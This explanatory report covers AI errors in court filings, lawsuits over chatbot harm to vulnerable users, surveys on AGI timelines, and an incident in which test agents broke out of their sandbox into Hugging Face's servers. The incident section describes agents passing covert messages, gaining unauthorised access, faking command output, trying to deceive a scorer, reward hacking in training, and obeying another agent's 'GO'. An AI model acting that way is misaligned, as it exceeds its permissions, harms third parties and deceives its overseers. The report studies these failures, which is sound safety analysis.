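Courts keep an unusually good public record of mistakes by language models, because opposing parties have every reason to check the cases cited in a filing and judges write down what happened. In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a worldwide database of such decisions. It contained more than 2,000 by November 2026, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Most concern people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

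### Invented cases in court filings

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October, when it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American. American entries involving lawyers numbered 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

Charlotin generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so an entry may record only a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 mention a professional sanction. Charlotin says in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some of these lawyers still win because they were right on the merits.

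Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Cases that do not exist made up 53%, wrong descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These shares partly reflect how easy each error is to catch. Looking up a citation is enough to show that a case does not exist, but finding a wrong description requires reading the case. The article also cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. Briefs with these faults look like ordinary legal work, and few of these briefs are likely to be recorded in the database of errors.

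An invented citation is a failure of factual recall, and a better memory or a search tool should make it rarer. A needless concession is closer to a reasoning failure, since avoiding it requires seeing how one point affects the rest of the case. Invented citations are the simpler error, but search has not eliminated them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

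The rising count does not show that models are getting worse. It is the product of three quantities:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing an error × share of those errors that a court records

At the pace of its first 283 days, 2026 would end with about 466 American entries involving lawyers, 2.25 times as many as 2025. This would happen if lawyers wrote 2.25 times as many filings with AI and nothing else changed. It would also happen if they wrote three times as many, the error rate halved, and courts recorded errors 1.5 times as often (3 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). Lawyers' use of AI is certainly growing. Hicks mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier, although these figures don't show how much each associate used it.

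eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) doubts that better detection explains much of the rise, because few cases from earlier years have come to light. But a judge who has learned to look for invented citations will look for them in new filings, and has little reason to reread briefs from closed cases. The small number of old cases is therefore weak evidence about how common the problem used to be.

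The database cannot show whether larger models make fewer of these errors. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name a tool. ChatGPT is named most often, but the name covers many models of very different ability. Between 30 and 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers.

In each of these cases, a person also failed to check the result, and warnings do not always help. An Indiana court allowed a man representing himself to file an index verifying his citations, but the index contained more invented material.

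### Mistakes by courts and public services

Invented material can do more harm in a court order than in a brief, because people must obey the order until a court withdraws it. A federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricts teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. The order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, contained invented passages of the law and attributed statements to fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and that the court called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its reasoning. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that explanation, cancelled the injunction in the case and reassigned the case to a different judge. In Colombia, the Supreme Court of Justice quashed an order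 in which a judge had used two false quotations from case law.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. In one recent case, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent before the High Court. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), the precedent is understood to have come from an AI response generated during an internet search. Charlotin lists another High Court case in which a lawyer's two invented precedents came from Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results. People can therefore rely on a language model without choosing to use one, which makes advice to "use AI carefully" less useful.

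Medicine produces much less public evidence than the courts do, because patients' notes are confidential and no opposing party checks them. The far larger count from the courts therefore does not show that models are more dangerous in law than in medicine. A CBC report reposted in home.social's *#aihallucinations* describes an audit in Ontario of AI note-taking tools intended for doctors. The tools gave incorrect or incomplete information, or hallucinated. These problems arose during procurement, so the audit is evidence that products offered to a health service were of poor quality, but it does not say how many patients were harmed.

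### Lawsuits over users in distress

In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users, including teenagers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports the states' claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. Florida had already sued in June. OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for different age groups, that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards.

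Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated their actions and share lawyers, and that the complaints contain large identical passages. The eight lawsuits are therefore not independent investigations. Five private complaints arrived in the same week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

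OpenAI faces dozens of other private suits, and Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of the product. In Connecticut, a man killed his mother and then himself, and a lawsuit alleges that the chatbot's responses deepened his mental health crisis. Another man says that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, but prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her because they considered the evidence insufficient.

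The complaints allege different kinds of fault. If a chatbot confirms a delusion because its training rewarded agreement, the fault is in the training goal, and a more capable model trained the same way could be more convincing. Wrong advice about medication is an error of fact, which better models should make less often. In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, the widow of one of the victims argues that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" in the accused man's messages or had never been properly designed to recognise a threat. The first would be a failure of multi-step reasoning, because connecting the dots requires an inference from many separate remarks, while the second would be the result of a decision by the developer.

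Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, which may be enough to establish that a company was at fault, but not whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and that, without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would die by suicide in a year. Some of these people will have talked to the chatbot about their troubles. There would be 10,500 deaths if the chatbot raised the rate by 5% and 9,500 if it lowered the rate by 5%. Even with the lower number, families could bring thousands of lawsuits with disturbing transcripts, while people whom a conversation helped would not appear in court records.

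To measure a chatbot's effect on its users, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who did not use it, or a company that introduced a safeguard for some users before others. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead in either direction, since lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each task requires an agent to use a particular security flaw in a program to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. However, they could reach an internal store of software packages that was connected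 to the internet. They found ways to use this store to leave messages for one another and reach outside websites.

This had begun during training. One agent left a note in the store on 12 May, and another gained internet access two weeks later. By 4 July, the agents had caused so much activity that the store stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people in charge of the repair did not know how significant the messages were. Testing resumed, and on 8 July the agents set up a new message board.

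Two days later, an agent found Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet. By 12 July, agents had gained administrator-level control of several groups of the company's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

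OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, study about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. The low overall share is therefore not very reassuring, since it depended mostly on how few agents found the board.

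About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, which suggests that differences in training mattered more than size. Confirming this would require knowing how many copies of each model started the test, because if OpenAI launched 19 times as many copies of the research model as of Sol, the two were equally likely to take part.

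### Bad reasoning, a wrong goal or a faulty test

The agents' motive was to pass the test. Many had received tasks that could not be solved as intended. According to Greenblatt (2026), agents on the board had found a general way within four hours to produce the secret text for any task without using the required flaw. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they obtained the text. They spent the following days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had earlier reported that they were looking for the answers themselves, and OpenAI still describes searching for solutions online as a primary reason for the attack.

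OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method. The agents already had the text it required, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Part of the failure was therefore an unusual kind of poor reasoning. The agents divided up the work, built shared tools and carried out long technical projects over several days, but much of this work rested on one false assumption. They misjudged whether it was worth continuing and persisted far too long. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study of AI research made the opposite mistake, giving up promising ideas too soon.

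The incident is mainly a case of agents competently pursuing the wrong goal. Better reasoning about the scorer would have prevented the attack, but it would not have made the agents more trustworthy. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that what they were doing was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the attack would help with cheating and because they tended to help other agents. One stopped over this concern, then continued when another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, treating that agent as if it had the authority to give permission. Others refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

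OpenAI traces that goal partly to training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a flaw in the testing software, copied the original package and received a high reward. A reward that depends only on the result encourages this behavior. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. More reasoning at test time did not make the agents more careful. Agents that used an extremely large amount of reasoning were responsible for most of the incident, and some took greater risks as they went on.

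The test was also badly designed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents had no good way to report that a task was impossible. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated such tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness, the tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This figure comes from OpenAI's own testing, but it suggests that the software around a model can greatly affect its safety as well as its score.

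OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This test favors the system, because the company improved it using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. An OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

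The chains of thought were nevertheless very informative, because many of these agents wrote openly about cheating, although experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them. The record of their actions was less reliable, since agents had successfully faked the output of a command in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automatic scorer, rarely a person.

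### What outsiders could investigate

The independent investigation had considerable limits. OpenAI set the period under review, agreed to seven questions and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they noted. They had six days on site and too many records to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies will work, so their report does not confirm the company's explanation.

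METR wants future investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's remedies address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Early accounts can change in that time. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said GPT-6 Astra was not involved and that incidents at two other organisations were separate.

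Reporting bias affects these incidents as well. The public learned of this attack because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it. An attack on a company that keeps poorer records might never become public. But one spectacular failure is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many tests all the developers run and how closely they monitor them. Errors in court filings also go undetected, probably in large numbers, but each does limited damage, whereas a single undetected incident involving an agent could be serious.

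### Pausing reinforcement learning

OpenAI responded by locking away the research model's parameters, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and moving staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August. The company resumed that run two days later and began releasing Astra in September.

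OpenAI's choice of what to pause fits its finding that cheating and forbidden communication grew during reinforcement learning, although next-token prediction also gives a model knowledge of computer security. The company now requires monitoring of chains of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules make scaling slower and more expensive, because monitoring takes computation and some research has to wait for safer equipment.

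OpenAI is also changing its rewards so that agents gain something for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Suppose an agent estimates that cheating has a 5% chance of earning one point, while stopping earns nothing. Cheating then earns 0.05 points on average, so an agent trained to maximise its score should cheat. If correctly reporting that the task is impossible earns 0.1 points, stopping to report this is better. Kalai and colleagues propose a similar remedy for hallucinations.

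Impossible tasks are difficult to distinguish from very hard ones. If OpenAI also rewards agents for stopping on the very hard ones, the agents will learn to give up on problems they could have solved. For example, no model has solved 198 of the tasks in ExploitGym, but that does not prove those tasks are impossible.

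## What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the most widely quoted survey about scaling. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues note in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

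The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which subjects to answer questions on, with 55% choosing reasoning and 31% choosing embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the share who chose the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Sampling error would then be at most seven percentage points, which still leaves a large majority. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose those questions.

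The question covers every current approach to AI, not just language models. It also does not define scaling up. A respondent who regarded reinforcement learning for reasoning as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI from the reasoning models that followed. The survey came out before GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Astra.

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a newer, much smaller survey of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% thought that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% that they are enough. With so small a sample, the first figure has a margin of error of about ten points. The gap between 76% and 52.4% is poor evidence that researchers have changed their minds, because the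 two surveys used different questions and different respondents. Someone who thinks scaling is unlikely to succeed could still say that current methods might be enough.

### Dates and definitions

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

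AI Impacts asked when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. The latest survey also asked when every occupation could be automated, and the answer was 2098. This makes little sense, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every job. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. The change of wording moved the forecast by 56 years, far more than the 19 years it moved over eight years of progress in AI.

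The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting competitions, mostly about geopolitics. Its members give the questions more thought than most survey respondents do. In the first three rounds, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

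The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

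Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If we allow for the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' forecasts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. AGI then reaches an even chance of having arrived in the late 2050s, later than the original forecasts suggest. This calculation is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

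| Survey | Answers collected | What has to happen | Middle forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
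| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-qualified person | 2029–2031 |

Different definitions of AGI probably explain much of the difference between the last three rows. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. A system that writes excellent software but can't do an auditor's job might meet the Cybernews definition but could fail the institute's because of that one occupation.

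Asking people what a panel will later believe can also cause confusion. In the panel's early rounds, the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each of several descriptions of AI progress. An answer of 20% for rapid progress could mean that a member expects a fifth of the panel to choose it, or that they see a 20% chance that everyone will. Critics pointed out that such an answer is not simply the probability of rapid progress, and the institute revised its report, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

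### Forecasters who changed their minds

The institute also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model is expected to complete 80% of the time. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the rise the experts had expected over the year had therefore already happened.

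The experts' longer forecast looks even more cautious. The horizon rose from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December, a rate of one doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave even odds that it would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies that each later doubling would take at least 2.4 years. The superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. Progress could slow that suddenly, but the experts may have been reluctant to extend a steep curve. Even if they were too cautious about software, they could still be right about AGI, because the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

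FutureSearch, a forecasting company, followed a group of forecasters who have publicly revised their dates for when most purely cognitive work will be automated. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that they generally moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch notes that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because they could make that revision immediately. By that standard, the back-and-forth is more reassuring than the AI Impacts results, which moved earlier in every round. The back-and-forth also suggests that forecasters respond strongly to the latest models, so a forecast made just after an impressive release may not last.

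### Extinction, misuse and the form of the question

AI Impacts asked survey respondents for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports an average answer of 18.2% across three versions of the question, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Because the question combined extinction with loss of power, the figures are not estimates of extinction alone.

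In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to answer in their own words, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. More common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%), jobs (7.1%), bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%). The team analysed 4,260 questionnaires from 99,516 invitations. The 7.6% response rate they report includes everyone who started the survey.

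Both results can be true. A researcher may see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that surveys asking for probabilities treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide uncertainty and disagreement. The objection is reasonable, but asking for only one worry also hides information, because it leaves out a person's second-greatest concern.

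Opinion may also have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. However, that question was about policy, so the answers aren't directly comparable with answers about what worries people most.

### What critics think is missing

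Yann LeCun proposes world models as an alternative to language models. A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. Someone who sees a glass near the edge of a table can predict that a push will break it without predicting where each piece will land. LeCun wants AI to learn from video and other sensory data to make predictions at this level of abstraction and use them to plan. He rejects the way developers currently use deep learning, which means neural networks with many layers, but Astral Codex Ten notes that he still expects AGI to come from it.

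The AAAI report contains a related argument for robots. A system that only reads text or watches video learns which things tend to occur together, while one that can act can test what causes what. According to the same chapter, though, a body is not strictly necessary for this. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to discover the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things out. Its results show that a language model can also learn from its own actions, at least in a small simulated world, but not that it could learn to work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

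Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which stores knowledge explicitly and applies rules to it. Given the rule for long multiplication, such a system can multiply numbers of any length. Many researchers agree with him to some extent. Of the AAAI respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. It is not clear what "half" would mean in practice. A language model that solves River Crossing by writing and running a search program already combines the two approaches, because the program follows explicit rules. Marcus can count that as support for his position even though OpenAI can also count it as a success for language models.

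François Chollet thinks large models are skilled but have little ability to learn new skills efficiently. He complained in 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his claim that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years". His company, Ndea, works on program synthesis, in which a computer looks for a short program that explains a few examples. This method suits the coloured grids of his first benchmark, where three examples can be enough to identify a rule. It is less obvious how it would help with tasks like writing a biography, for which there is no short program.

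Ilya Sutskever has moved furthest from his earlier faith in scale. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He compared current models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who also does well after only 100 hours. In his view, this would explain why models score so well on tests and still make basic mistakes at work. He did not say exactly which new idea would fix this, so his position is harder to test than LeCun's or Marcus's.

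All these critics except Marcus now have a company or institute that pursues the alternative they recommend. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models, and Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded in 2024. Like the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, some of these critics therefore need investors, though this does not make them wrong.

### Chinese scientists and several routes at once

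For their report on Chinese views of large language models, Hannas and colleagues collected public statements by leading scientists and looked for research papers that addressed the models' weaknesses. They found 35 papers from 2021 or later by searching a large database for terms such as "AGI" and "LLM", and 43 more by searching the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic, and a subject expert selected 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of Chinese research on problems that keep large models from reaching general intelligence.

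The expert chose the 24 papers because they dealt with the models' faults. The sample therefore shows that serious criticism exists in China, but not how common it is or how many Chinese researchers expect those faults to disappear with scale. Almost all the material also predates DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, the month the report appeared.

Zhu Songchun rejects scaling most firmly. He founded his institute on the premise that models trained on vast amounts of data are a dead end. He says they are impossible to interpret, may leak data and cannot reason mathematically. Astra's scores on FrontierMath have since weakened his claim about mathematics. Researchers later extracted most of a novel from several commercial products, which supports his concern about leaks.

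Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the large language model company Zhipu, told an audience that the scaling law "still has a long way to go", but he does not think that this guarantees AGI. He argues that human-level AI must be "embodied in the world", and that studying how the brain works may inspire better designs. Hannas and colleagues also quote Huang Tiejun, the former head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who expects the scaling laws to keep working but doubts that they will lead all the way to AGI. He wants models to process information from several senses in real time.

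Zeng Yi, who heads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more radical. He is building a system from spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons communicate through timed pulses, as brain cells do. He believes AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial to people only if it mirrors the brain's structure and mechanisms and the laws of natural evolution. His claim is hard to accept unless "truly meaningful" means more than useful, because people already use language models, which do not copy the brain closely, to write software and to help prove new results about prime numbers.

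The Chinese state supports several of these routes. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued a plan with four items on large models (algorithms, data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware) and a fifth on "new paths" to general AI, including robots and brain-inspired systems. The vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for multiple routes in March 2024. A month later Beijing's Haidian District, home to more than 1,300 AI companies, published a three-year plan for embodied AI. Hannas and colleagues fear that American companies, which have concentrated on language models, could struggle to switch to another route if those models do not lead to AGI. But the Chinese announcements do not show how much money each route received, and more than 90 of Haidian's companies were developing large models.

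### Why company leaders expect success

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several sciences within two, and that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said AI is already beginning to pass human-level AGI. When OpenAI released Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the AGI era, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

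This optimism rests partly on extrapolation. In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschool child and GPT-4 to a bright secondary-school pupil. He argued that a similar increase in computation, together with better methods, could bring AGI by 2027. The comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, although GPT-4 had far more factual knowledge than any pupil and could still fail at a simple puzzle.

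Another reason is that AI can help to build better AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a view common among people who work on AI and its safety, that AI systems will automate most AI research within a few years and the faster progress will soon produce systems far more capable than any person. On this view, scaling doesn't have to supply every missing ability directly, because the models can look for new methods themselves. Williams points out that each step of this argument combines a claim about the direction of AI with a claim about its speed, and a sceptic can accept one without the other. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did all the engineering for a research paper but chose poor ideas and gave up on good ones. Such agents could speed up research considerably without being able to make an advance as important as the transformer.

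Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Fortune (2025) that companies had made big investments which "have to pay off". He thinks they even use warnings about danger to suggest that only they can be trusted with the technology. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics questions whether a company benefits when people believe its product will end humanity. Amodei has since called for slower development, which would delay his own company's products. A person's stake in the outcome is a good reason to give their forecast less weight, but it is no reason to doubt results that outsiders can check, such as a proof.

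### Whether a missing idea means a long wait

It is consistent to believe that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and that it will arrive soon, although many sceptics reason that AGI is far away because it needs a new idea. Of the 103 respondents in the Cybernews survey, about 68 thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and about 54 thought that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least about 19 people must therefore have given both answers, though some of them may have answered carelessly.

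Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that if AGI needs a new idea, the likely wait depends on how far back in the history of AI the last comparable idea lies. His rule of thumb is that the chance of still waiting after t more years is a/(a + t), where a is the number of years since that last idea. This gives a 25% chance of a successor to the transformer within three years. If AGI needs something as basic as modern deep learning, which is about sixteen years old, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

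An idea also takes time to become a product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander thinks most of this time went into building larger models and that companies now have the computing power to scale up a new design quickly. He also answers the objection that researchers have already found the easiest ideas by arguing that the number of researchers has grown.

The estimate depends heavily on how many ideas are missing. If AGI needs two ideas as important as the transformer, and researchers can look for both at once, the chance of finding both within three years is about 6% (0.25²). If the search for the second can begin only after someone finds the first, the chance falls to about 4%. LeCun's world models, Marcus's symbols and Chollet's efficient learning could describe much the same missing ability or three separate problems. Alexander's argument is a good reply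 to people who think that one new idea must take decades, but it is weak against the view that several are missing.

### Failed predictions and open bets

Both sides have made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong. In early 2022 LeCun said that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT's successors answer such questions easily. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 was released. His complaint in that essay that such systems are unreliable has held up better, since court filings have cited cases that AI invented.

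Optimists have mostly been wrong about dates. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still need radiologists. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen across the industry. Whether a prediction counts as correct can also depend on interpretation. Aschenbrenner's essay, also titled *Situational Awareness*, predicted that the best AI would remain in private hands. One scorecard marks this as wrong because strong models are available to download, but notes that the prediction holds if it refers only to the very best models.

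When a model does something that a critic said no such model could do, the critic's reason was wrong, or at least incomplete. But a series of missed deadlines for AGI weakens optimists' forecasts more than their claim that scaling is enough, because they can move the date and keep the theory.

Some critics have said what would change their minds. When o3 did well on his first benchmark in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does not meet this standard if the foundation can design a fourth version that is easy for people but hard for models. Also in December 2024, Marcus publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within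 hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. If Marcus loses, he could still claim that the system that did the tasks contained symbolic parts.

If a model trained mainly on text learned practical physical work as quickly as a person does, that would be strong evidence against LeCun's position. It would be strong evidence against Sutskever's if a larger model, trained by current methods, learned a new job from as few examples as a good employee needs. Amodei's predictions from Davos have dates, and the first, about software developers, can be checked in January 2027.
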